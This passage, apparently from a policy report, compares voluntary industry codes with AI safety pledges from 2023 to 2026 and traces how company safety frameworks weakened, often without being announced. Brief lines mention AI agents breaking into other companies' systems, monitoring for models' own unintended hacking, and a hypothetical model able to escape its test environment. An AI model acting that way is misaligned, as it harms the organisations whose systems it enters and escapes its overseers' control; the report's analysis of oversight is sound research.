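The researchers raised their requirements, most of all in 2020, when they added questions about algorithms and targeted advertising, so the falling top score doesn't mean that the companies got worse. Most companies that appeared in both the 2018 and 2019 editions disclosed more in the second.

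Twitter ranked first twice without ever belonging to the Global Network Initiative, so good disclosure didn't require membership. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and dismissed most of its staff, it published no full transparency report until 2024. Its high scores had reflected what the old management chose to publish, and the new owner had no obligation to continue.

### Audits, expulsion, buyers, rivals and the law

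| | Responsible Care in the US | Forest certification | Global Network Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | None at first, mandatory from 2005 | FSC from the start; SFI optional from 1998, later required | Assessors whom the company chooses and pays |
| Expulsion | None for non-compliance in its early years | Auditors can withdraw certificates; both schemes have cut off companies | Possible, but no known case |
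| Buyer pressure | Weak | Strong among large retailers | Weak |
| Rival codes | SOCMA's code for speciality chemical makers | The FSC and SFI compete directly | A telecom group, most of which joined in 2017 |
| Threat of law | Stricter regulation after Bhopal | A failed treaty, then laws on imported wood | A bill in Congress that never passed |

All three fields moved towards outside audits, which supports the view that a voluntary code can gain stronger procedures over time. The chemical industry provides the best evidence on what audits achieve by themselves, and that evidence is discouraging. The FSC's rules specify more precisely what a company must do in the forest, which gives its auditors more to check.

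Expulsions were rare but did happen. The American Forest & Paper Association expelled more than a dozen companies in the 1990s for failing to meet the requirements of the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and the Forest Stewardship Council cut its ties with Asia Pulp & Paper in 2007 over the destruction of forests in Indonesia. A timber company that lost its certificate could lose customers, which probably mattered more than the lobbying and advice a chemical company would lose by leaving its association.

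King and Lenox thought nuclear power had a better arrangement. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. The institute twice took an unfavourable assessment to the federal nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The industry had few companies and little price competition, so operators had less to gain from cutting corners. They also faced a regulator that could shut their plants, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". AI also has few frontier developers, but they compete fiercely, and the United States has no AI regulator with similar powers.

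Rival codes had mixed effects. The SFI gave companies an alternative to the FSC's stricter rules, but competition for the same retailers also gave it a reason to improve. In the chemical industry, SOCMA's *ChemStewards White Paper* (2026) describes an alternative to Responsible Care that has served makers of speciality chemicals for more than twenty years. Like Responsible Care, it uses third-party verification, so a company that chooses it still faces outside checks. A rival code is most likely to weaken standards when buyers can't tell the codes apart or don't care which one a company follows. Few buyers of AI services currently require a particular safety pledge, so AI companies lack the pressure that Home Depot put on timber suppliers.

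The law played a different part in each field. Fear of regulation helped to start Responsible Care, but the regulation that followed did more to make the association raise its requirements, because the original code then required little beyond the law. The threat from Congress faded soon after the Global Network Initiative began, but the initiative kept growing. The threat of legislation can therefore explain why companies sign a code better than it can explain what the code becomes twenty years later.

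### Who joins, and who is left for comparison

Selection can make a voluntary code look better or worse than it is. Responsible Care attracted companies that were already dirtier than their peers. Without correcting for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in an early version of their study that members' plants had a pollution intensity about 20 percent higher than other plants. The correction reduced the estimate to between 3 and 5 percent, which was not distinguishable from zero, so most of the apparent harm was due to which companies had joined.

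*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats this adverse selection as one of the main obstacles to self-regulation. Companies with poor records have the most to gain from a code's good name if it can't keep them out. In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association codes and found that dirtier firms tended to join the ones without real sanctions. The SFI, which had expelled members, did not show that pattern. Sanctions can therefore improve the average performance of a code's members by changing who wants to join, even before any member changes its behaviour.

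In other cases, the companies that join are the ones that find it easiest. The destruction of tropical forests had alarmed campaigners before Rio, but most certified forest is in Europe and North America, where owners often already followed national forestry laws. Certified forests may be in better condition than uncertified ones for that reason alone. The internet companies that accepted assessments in 2008 had just faced public anger over China, and they might have adopted new procedures without a shared code. Comparing them with companies that had not faced such anger would overstate the code's effect.

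The choice of cases also introduces survivorship bias. People study Responsible Care, the FSC and the Global Network Initiative because they lasted long enough to be interesting, while codes that collapsed or were forgotten leave fewer records. These three cases are therefore evidence that voluntary codes sometimes gain audits and stricter rules, but not of how often they do.

The chemical studies could correct for selection because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions, in the same units, from before the code began. No such record exists for AI. To find out whether the 2023 White House commitments made companies test their models more thoroughly, a researcher would need to know how much testing signatories and non-signatories did before July 2023, and most of them have never published this.

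## Whether voluntary pledges delay or displace regulation

Companies that fear regulation, as American chemical makers did when they adopted Responsible Care, may hope that a pledge will persuade legislators not to regulate them. Pre-emption by pledge occurs when a voluntary pledge weakens or delays binding regulation, whether or not companies intend it to. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" for a federal law overriding state laws.) A pledge that weakens or delays regulation can leave the public less protected than it would otherwise have been, even if the pledge makes companies do more.

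### A pledge just large enough to prevent a campaign

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, treated pre-emption as a form of deterrence. Consumers who want a law have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and effort. Companies can deter them by voluntarily reducing pollution until a law would add too little to justify a campaign. Monopolists also deter rivals from entering their markets, but usually by making entry less profitable, whereas these companies deter lobbying by making consumers better off.

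A made-up example about AI testing shows how large the pledge has to be. Suppose the first unit of testing is worth $19 million to the public, and each additional unit is worth $2 million less than the one before. If the public campaigns, it will win a law that requires 8 units, worth $96 million in total. The campaign costs $32 million, so without a pledge it is clearly worthwhile.

Now suppose the companies pledge 4 units. The law would add only the last four units, which are worth 11 + 9 + 7 + 5 = $32 million. That equals the cost of the campaign, so the public has no reason to start one. If testing costs the companies $5 million a unit and fighting the campaign would cost them another $10 million, the two outcomes compare as follows.

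| $ million | Campaign and law (8 units) | Pledge and no law (4 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of testing to the public | 96 | 64 |
| Cost of the campaign | −32 | 0 |
| Cost of testing to the companies | −40 | −20 |
| Companies' lobbying costs | −10 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 44 |

The public ends up with $64 million either way, while the companies save $30 million, so pre-emption can raise welfare in the model. The gain comes entirely from avoiding the costs of a political fight. Without those costs, the law would be worth $56 million and the pledge only $44 million.

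This result depends on the public knowing what testing is worth. If each unit of testing is worth twice as much as people think, they still accept the pledge, but it leaves them $32 million worse off than the law would have. The total is $110 million with the law and $108 million with the pledge. This matters for AI because few people can judge how much a safety test reduces the risk of a severe accident.

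A weaker threat also produces a shallower pledge. If the campaign cost $60 million, pledging 2 units of testing would be enough to prevent it, and at $96 million the companies wouldn't need to pledge anything. If campaigners disbanded after the first pledge and had to spend $60 million to start again, the companies could cut their testing from 4 units to 2 without provoking a new campaign. AI developers could cut back more easily than a polluter that has already installed expensive equipment.

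Maxwell and colleagues also studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups to gauge the threat of regulation. They found that companies reduced their releases when membership grew. This supports the first half of the theory, that companies do more when they fear a law, but it doesn't establish that their efforts prevented one.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a contest over time that includes boycotts. When no regulator is active, a company regulates itself to avoid or end a boycott. When a regulator is active, the company regulates itself to forestall public regulation, and activists use boycotts to make regulation more likely. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays. Such delays matter more when a technology changes as quickly as AI does.

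### How voters, activists and officials respond

The model assumes that people want less regulation once companies have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments with voters, government officials and environmental activists, whom they reached with help from the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group. They asked participants to consider companies' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much participants still wanted stricter government rules.

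Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, including activists and officials, who follow environmental policy more closely than most voters and might have been expected to see through a weak programme. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The numerical example shows one reason. If only half the companies pledge 4 units and the rest do nothing, the average is 2 units, and a $32 million campaign for a law is still worthwhile because the law would add $60 million of value. A pledge can therefore become better at preventing a law as more companies join, even if each signatory does no more than before.

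Behavioural scientists found a similar effect in 2019 with a small government policy instead of a company's pledge. In six experiments, they asked participants whether they would adopt a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could also adopt a nudge, a rule that enrolled households in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out. These participants could support the nudge without giving up the tax.

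| Participants and set-up | Support for the tax alone or considered first | Support when the nudge was also available or came first |
|---|---|---|
| 201 people online | 70% | 55% |
| 800 people online, tax described neutrally to half of them | 72% | 63%* |
| The other half, told about higher living costs | 46% | 38%* |
| About 400 people online, also told about higher living costs | 45% | 26% |
| About 400 people online, order of the policies varied | 61% | 43% |
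| About 320 alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| About 380 people online, order varied again | 70% | 60%* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Support for the carbon tax stayed at 44 percent when the researchers offered a nudge for retirement savings instead of the green nudge, so participants weren't simply reluctant to adopt two policies. People who considered the tax first supported the green nudge as much as the other participants did.

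The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would do. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 72 percent among people who read that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. It was 73 percent among those who instead read that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

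A government could apply this to AI by saying plainly how little a new pledge requires. The Biden administration's phrase "only a first step" may have discouraged people from treating the 2023 commitments as a solution. But the phrase is vaguer than the warning tested in the experiment, because it doesn't specify how much more is needed.

These experiments measured opinions about hypothetical policies, so the effect on legislation could be much smaller. The carbon tax would also have raised the participants' own bills. The visible costs of AI safety rules fall mainly on companies, so voters may have less reason to look for an easier alternative.

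### When a pledge makes a law easier to pass

Two other studies found that companies' announcements can increase support for a law requiring the practices the companies had just adopted, though the effect differed with people's political orientation. Malhotra and colleagues studied rules stricter than the companies' own programmes. Both findings could therefore be true of the same pledge, which might persuade voters that every company should meet its standard but that none needs to exceed it. A law codifying the pledge would then become more likely, and a stricter law less likely.

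Innes and Sam (2008) studied a voluntary American programme to reduce toxic chemicals and listed several reasons why a company might cut pollution without being forced to. It may want to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or it may want to bring about tighter standards because they would raise its rivals' costs.

In the earlier example, a company that already pays for 4 units of testing would pay nothing extra under a law that requires 4, while a rival that does no testing would have to spend $20 million. Raising the requirement to 8 units would add $20 million to each company's costs. The first company therefore has a strong reason to support a law that requires 4 units and a much weaker one to support a law that requires 8. It could sincerely support regulation, but only up to the level of its own pledge.

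A voluntary programme can also give legislators information they would otherwise lack. Once several companies have tried a safety test, officials can find out what it costs and whether it detects anything useful. They can copy wording that has worked and avoid requirements that companies found impossible to interpret. These benefits depend on companies disclosing what they learned, so a pledge that lets them keep their test results private is of little use to legislators.

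European car makers had a voluntary emissions target before they faced a stricter law. In 1998, their trade association promised to reduce the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The European Union set up a scheme to monitor their progress. Emissions fell, but new cars averaged about 154 grams in 2008. In 2009, the EU adopted a binding target of 130 grams, which it phased in by 2015 and backed with fines.

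Supporters of voluntary pledges can argue that the agreement gave regulators ten years of data and a clear failure to cite, while critics can argue that it postponed binding limits for ten years. The pledge delayed regulation if European governments would otherwise have agreed on a law in 1998, but that is unclear from the dates alone. If not, it may have helped them agree on one later.

### The nearest evidence on AI

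We found no survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 that directly tests whether AI pledges reduce support for regulation. The available studies cover the related questions of what kind of regulation people prefer and whether they trust AI companies.

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for governing AI that differed in their aims, whether governments or technology companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Overall, people preferred government to company authority by only about 3 percentage points. Their preference for safety over innovation was four times as large.

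The preference for government authority also varied. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States favoured it, those in Brazil slightly favoured self-regulation, and those in India and South Africa had no significant preference. For AI in the workplace, the combined sample had no clear preference. If people care much more whether rules aim at safety than who runs them, a company pledge with ambitious safety language might satisfy many of them. But Lundgren and Tallberg didn't tell respondents that companies had already made a pledge, so their results can't show whether a pledge would have this effect.

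American polls suggest firmer opposition to a purely voluntary approach. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its question put the two options side by side, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents had to weigh several features at once. Both factors could help explain why the gap is much larger than in Lundgren and Tallberg's results.

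Responses to another question in the same poll look more like crowding out. Support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 percent when people could choose standards instead. Some of that fall would be expected from adding a third option. In the carbon tax experiments, by contrast, people could choose both policies and many still abandoned the tax. The data centre standards would also have been rules rather than pledges, so the result is more relevant to weak laws competing with strong ones than to pledges displacing laws.

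Distrust of AI companies might limit any crowding out. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 43 percent of 1,690 American adults thought companies' proposals for AI regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who doubt a pledge may respond like the participants who learned that the green nudge would do little. But 33 percent weren't sure, and they might be easier to persuade.

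Reassuring messages about AI can reduce support for regulating it, at least when they concern the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American participants positive messages about AI's environmental effects. The messages made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. A pledge could have a similar effect if people took it as good news about safety, though the messages in this study described the technology's effects and included no company promises.

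A direct experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about a pledge by all leading developers, a pledge by some of them, or no pledge, and then ask everyone about the same binding law. Another group could read about the pledge by all developers and how little it requires. To test whether support for codifying the pledge rises while support for a law that goes further falls, the survey would need to ask about both kinds of law.

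### Telling displacement from preparation in real legislation

The selection problem in the Responsible Care studies also affects historical comparisons of pledges and laws. Suppose that, in a hypothetical group of 100 industries, half face a serious threat of regulation. Without pledges, 30 of those 50 would get a law. All 50 make pledges, and only 20 get a law. The other 50 industries make no pledges, and 5 of them get a law. A researcher would find laws in 40 percent of the industries with pledges and 10 percent of those without, and might conclude that pledges lead to regulation, even though they prevented 10 laws.

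The bias can also run the other way. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argued that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has already made a tax infeasible. Few laws would then follow the agreements, and an observer could wrongly blame the agreements when the political opposition was the cause.

More detailed evidence about bills and lobbying can help.

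| Evidence | More likely if the pledge displaced a law | More likely if the pledge prepared the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bills already under discussion | Sponsors narrow or drop them soon after the pledge | Sponsors continue and borrow its wording or data |
| Lobbying by signatories | They cite the pledge as a reason not to legislate | They ask legislators to bind their rivals too |
| The pledge after a bill fails | Companies relax it | Companies keep or strengthen it |
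| Similar places without the pledge | Laws arrive sooner or are stricter | Laws arrive later or are weaker |

None of these signs is conclusive. A legislator who never wanted a bill can use a pledge as an excuse to drop it. A company may ask for a law that matches its pledge while lobbying against a stricter one, so researchers would need to examine its position on specific provisions. If a company relaxes its pledge after a bill fails, the cause may be increased competition rather than the bill's failure.

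The last comparison in the table is the most useful in principle but difficult for AI, because the leading developers sell the same models in many countries and their pledges usually apply in all of them. A researcher could instead compare provisions within the same bills. If legislators were more likely to drop requirements that companies had already pledged to meet than equally costly requirements that no pledge covered, that would be evidence of displacement. If the pledged requirements survived more often, codification would be the better explanation, and the researcher could then check whether the law went beyond the pledge.

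## Government-brokered AI pledges compared, 2023 to 2026

Governments have brokered four main sets of joint pledges by AI companies: at the White House in July 2023, in Seoul in 2024, in New Delhi in February 2026, and at the White House again in September 2026. Comparing the texts shows whether each set committed companies to more than the one before, but not how much any company changed as a result.

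### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the first eight commitments in July 2023. They promised to have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangerous uses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, study societal harms such as bias, and build AI to help with problems like cancer and climate change.

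A company that released a powerful new model without a public report would clearly have broken one of these promises. It is harder to say when a company has failed to "prioritize" research. Companies also already had commercial reasons to build AI for medicine. The text had no deadlines, and nobody had the job of checking whether companies kept their promises.

The commitments also covered fewer models than the publicity suggested. In the official fact sheet, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their AI systems before release. But in the full text, promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4. A company could release a cheaper model about as capable as GPT-4 without outside testing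 and still comply.

Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and the drafters changed this limit for them. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with its developer's own best model. If the industry frontier is at 100 on some scale of capability and a company's best model is at 60, only the September text covers a new model from that company at 80. Without this change, the pledge would have required little of the new companies, because few of them built frontier models.

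The September text was looser in other ways. Testers had to pay attention to weapons, hacking and the other listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Red-teaming and information sharing also had to be consistent with companies' contracts. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) lists Apple as the sixteenth signatory.

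The companies had promised to set up or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. They may have been planning it before making the pledge, but a lasting institution of this kind could make a later pledge easier to keep.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. On average, they earned just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the original seven companies did much better on average than those that joined later. The average for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, but that commitment didn't require companies to publish their security measures, so a low score may reflect secrecy as well as neglect.

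The signatories intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the sixteen companies whether they would keep to the commitments. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The commitments had no expiry date, but their status was unclear because no one was in charge of them.

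### Seoul's promise to stop

The Biden administration had consulted twenty governments about its commitments, including Britain, South Korea, France and India, which later hosted AI summits. The British and South Korean governments built directly on the American text when they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), condenses all eight White House commitments, describes them as current best practice, and adds new ones.

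Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds, or levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless reduced. If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that its safeguards kept the remaining risk below that level. "In the extreme", companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

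This is the only pause commitment in the series. It is weak because each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether its models have crossed them. A company could promise to stop only if a model gave terrorists a complete recipe for a biological weapon, and would then not have to stop for a model that gave them substantial but incomplete help.

The commitments use "will" for the main duties and "should" for many of the details that would have made them harder to evade. Companies "will" set thresholds, but the thresholds "should" be defined with input from trusted actors, including governments "as appropriate". Companies "will" be open about how they carry out the commitments, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also commit to explaining how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking their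 work, so a company could comply by saying that no outsider was involved.

According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed in Seoul to work on shared risk thresholds before the French summit. Shared thresholds would have prevented each company from choosing a convenient one.

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven included xAI and companies from France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. The UK government added more names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, three days before the French summit opened, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

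About a dozen of the Seoul signatories had published a safety framework by the end of the Paris summit, although xAI's was only a draft. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitment to publish one required little of them at first. Most of the others published their first framework between the two summits. Some might have done so anyway, but because of the deadline, this part of the Seoul text has a better claim to depth than anything in the 2023 commitments.

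### Other subjects in Paris and New Delhi

The Paris AI summit of February 2025 produced no shared thresholds and no new joint safety pledge from frontier developers. About sixty countries signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It noted the earlier voluntary commitments but did not add to them. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Some technology companies joined a coalition, but it concerned AI's environmental effects rather than safety.

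The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, did produce company pledges. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments alongside Indian companies such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The Hindustan Times' *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* reports that they promised to publish, by the following summit in Switzerland, statistics on how people use their systems. They also agreed to evaluate how well their models work in different languages and cultures.

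The language pledge is loose. Companies "aspire" to improve performance for users around the world, in the text quoted by Mint's *AI Summit* (2026), and may choose which languages, tests and systems to evaluate. The promise to publish usage statistics is more specific, and outsiders can easily see whether a company has kept it. But Anthropic and OpenAI had both published such research in 2025, so the promise may have required little new from them. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* expected companies to report their progress through existing channels, such as a reporting framework that grew out of G7 talks.

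Neither pledge concerned severe risks. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* introduces an essay that traces the summits' shift from existential risk at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023 to "secure and trusted AI" in New Delhi. The American government had also lost interest in common international rules. Its delegation used the Indian summit to argue for "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

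### The White House accord of 2026

Seven months later, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the White House returned to the subject of safety. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on 29 September 2026. Its full title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump posted the text on his social network, Truth Social, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of its provisions. Each company commits to four layers of control:

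1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
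4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord had no deadlines, but the administration and the companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December 2026. They committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The wording for the board committee is weaker, since companies "will aim" to have it meet by that date to review compliance.

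| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 16, later 20 | At least 9 | 6 |
| Main subject | Testing, security, disclosure and societal harms | Severe risks | Usage data and languages | Controls on frontier models |
| Typical wording | "Commit to", but also "work toward" | "Will" for main duties, "should" for many details | "Aspire" | "Implement", "empower", "designate" |
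| Deadline | None | Framework due by the Paris summit | Usage statistics due by the next summit | None in the text; dates added in December |
| Outside check | Independent experts help to test models | Companies explain whether outsiders are involved | No dedicated auditor | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| What companies publish | Reports on major new models | A framework, and reasons for changing approach | Usage statistics | Nothing required |
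| If safeguards fall short | No stated consequence | Don't develop or deploy the model | Not applicable | Fix the problem |

### What the accord adds and leaves out

The external auditor is the main addition. Under the 2023 commitments, outside experts helped test models, but nobody outside the company had to examine how it handled the results. If testers found that a model could escape from its test environment, the company could file their report, release the model unchanged, and still have kept its promise to test. An auditor who examines the company's controls should notice that nobody fixed the problem, and can tell directors as well as the managers who wanted to release the model.

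The board committee is also new to the series, but one signatory, OpenAI, has had a safety and security committee on its board since 2024. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that many developers already have internal safety teams, so the first two layers probably require even less change.

How much the audit achieves depends on what "as intended" means. If a company intends its controls to catch only the most blatant hacking, an auditor can truthfully report that they work as intended. Responsible Care's audits had the same weakness. The minimum standards due in January could help if they set a common level of safety, but they will help less if each company writes its own.

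The accord also doesn't define who counts as an independent auditor. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, testing methods or public disclosure, and that it doesn't explain what a board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. No federal agency supervises compliance, and there are no penalties. A company can choose and pay its own auditor, as members of the Global Network Initiative do.

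Several earlier promises have no counterpart in the four layers. The 2023 signatories promised to report publicly on their models, protect model weights and reward people who found flaws. The Seoul signatories promised to publish thresholds, give public reasons for any change of approach and, in the extreme, not release a model at all. A company could satisfy the accord without publishing anything about its safety work, although the accord doesn't cancel the earlier promises and all six companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

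Some coverage overstated what the accord contains. Sanger (2026), comparing the two White House pledges, wrote that the companies had agreed to let outside specialists work alongside their developers and warn of problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this in an essay earlier that month, but the accord's third layer requires only an independent auditor or evaluator, who could visit once a year and never see a model in training.

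### A repeat of 2023 or a first step towards law

Sanger thought the accord closely resembled the Biden agreement. In both cases a president gathered many of the same companies, which agreed to monitor themselves because regulation couldn't keep up with the technology. He doubted that this approach, which had seemed plausible in 2023, was enough three years later, after the companies' own safeguards had failed. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments and has since consulted for Anthropic, told him that the Biden team had known pledges wouldn't be enough and had therefore followed them with an executive order. Trump later revoked that order.

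A sentence near the end of the accord supports the more hopeful reading: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The National Law Review's article suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as a pledge. Congress could require the same four layers and let regulators decide who may audit and what auditors must test. By early 2027, legislators may be able to draw on some experience with these audits.

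The 2026 accord, however, is weaker than the 2023 document on legislation. The 2023 document stated that managing AI's risks "will require new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", and the Biden administration promised to pursue legislation. The 2026 accord says only that codification "may make sense" at some point. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, praised the accord as far better than waiting years for an international agreement, so at least one prominent supporter sees it as a substitute for stronger rules.

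A later president or Congress could still use the accord as a template, despite Trump's opposition. Its usefulness will depend partly on whether legislators can see the audit results, which the accord doesn't guarantee. There is already a precedent for secrecy in the separate voluntary scheme Trump ordered in June 2026 for the government to review frontier models before release. By 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking him to publish the scheme's framework.

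The December meeting is better evidence that the accord is a first step, because it set target dates for all four layers, whereas the 2023 commitments never had a timetable. Although the accord covers less than those commitments, the government has done more to follow it up.

### Whether the series deepened

The pledges deepened once, between the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments. The Seoul drafters kept the earlier promises, though only in outline, and added promises to publish safety frameworks, set risk thresholds, and not develop or deploy a model if its risks could not be kept below those thresholds. Many companies then published frameworks for the first time. More companies also signed, from more countries.

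That progress stopped at Paris, where governments didn't agree on the shared thresholds they had promised to work on. The New Delhi pledges covered other subjects. The 2026 accord revived the safety pledges in a different form, with stronger internal oversight but no public commitments on when to stop. It also has fewer members, all of them American. Amazon and Microsoft signed both of the earlier safety pledges but not this one.

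None of these texts required the next one to be stronger, even through an unenforced clause like the one in the Paris climate agreement. The closest equivalent in Seoul was a promise to keep investing in the ability to carry out the commitments, which could improve a company's testing without raising its standards. Companies could also let their approach "evolve" to be stricter or looser, as long as they publicly explained why.

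The pledges also had no permanent host. A different government led each stage, until the White House returned to the subject under a president who had revoked his predecessor's AI order. Each host could choose its own theme, and no permanent body was responsible for comparing a new draft with the previous text. The signatories of the 2026 accord have at least agreed to keep meeting, which could let them raise their own standards. But Crowell & Moring warns that rivals who set standards together may face antitrust claims, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

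## Company safety frameworks compared version by version

Twelve developers have published a safety framework of the kind promised in Seoul. Anthropic was the first, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind, Naver and the coding start-up Magic published theirs between May and July 2024. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia followed in February 2025.

Some important developers still have no framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al.) listed six companies that had signed the commitments in Seoul but not published a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

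By September 2026, seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and Nvidia had not, so on paper their commitments had ossified while AI systems became far more capable.

### Tracing 710 commitments

To find out what the revisions changed, Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. The collection contained nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and he traced the changes in twelve of them. Five of the seven pairs he left out were Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit.

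For each pair, he matched every commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one, coded what happened to it, and then searched the later version for additions. He ranked "will" as the strongest wording, followed by "aim to", "may", and "recommend", so a commitment's wording could decide the result. He counted a commitment again each time its framework changed, for a total of 710.

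Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation of a revision would learn about each change. Three cases show how he decided:

- Meta used to promise not to release a model with a "high" level of risk. It now allows release if safeguards reduce the risk enough, and its changelog describes the change. Zhu coded this as announced.
- Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one every twelve. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not the direction, so he coded this as partially announced.
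- OpenAI had promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing. It replaced this with a clause that leaves outside testing to its own discretion, and its twelve-item changelog doesn't mention the change. He coded this as silent.

The silent revision rate is the share of significant changes that a company's explanation doesn't identify. Eight of the twelve pairs came with an explanation, and they contained 392 such changes. Companies announced 140 of them, partially announced 134 and passed over 118. Zhu's strict rate counts partial announcements as silent:

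(118 + 134) / 392 = 252 / 392 = 64 percent

His lenient rate counts only the changes that companies did not mention at all, which gives 118 of 392, or 30 percent. The four xAI pairs have no rate because xAI never published an explanation of its revisions.

Under the strict rate, 70 percent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. Under the lenient rate, the figures were almost the same, at 33 and 30 percent. Companies therefore tended to mention the subject of a weakened commitment without making clear that they had weakened it. Zhu doesn't infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more eager to describe new features. He proposes requiring developers to list every change.

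Companies can also edit a framework without changing its version number. Meta did this in March 2025, when it replaced version 1.1 with a different text. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, whereas the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

### How many commitments became weaker

Of the 306 existing commitments that companies changed, they weakened, removed or relocated 230, or 75 percent. They also added 173 new ones.

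| Revision | Commitments in earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
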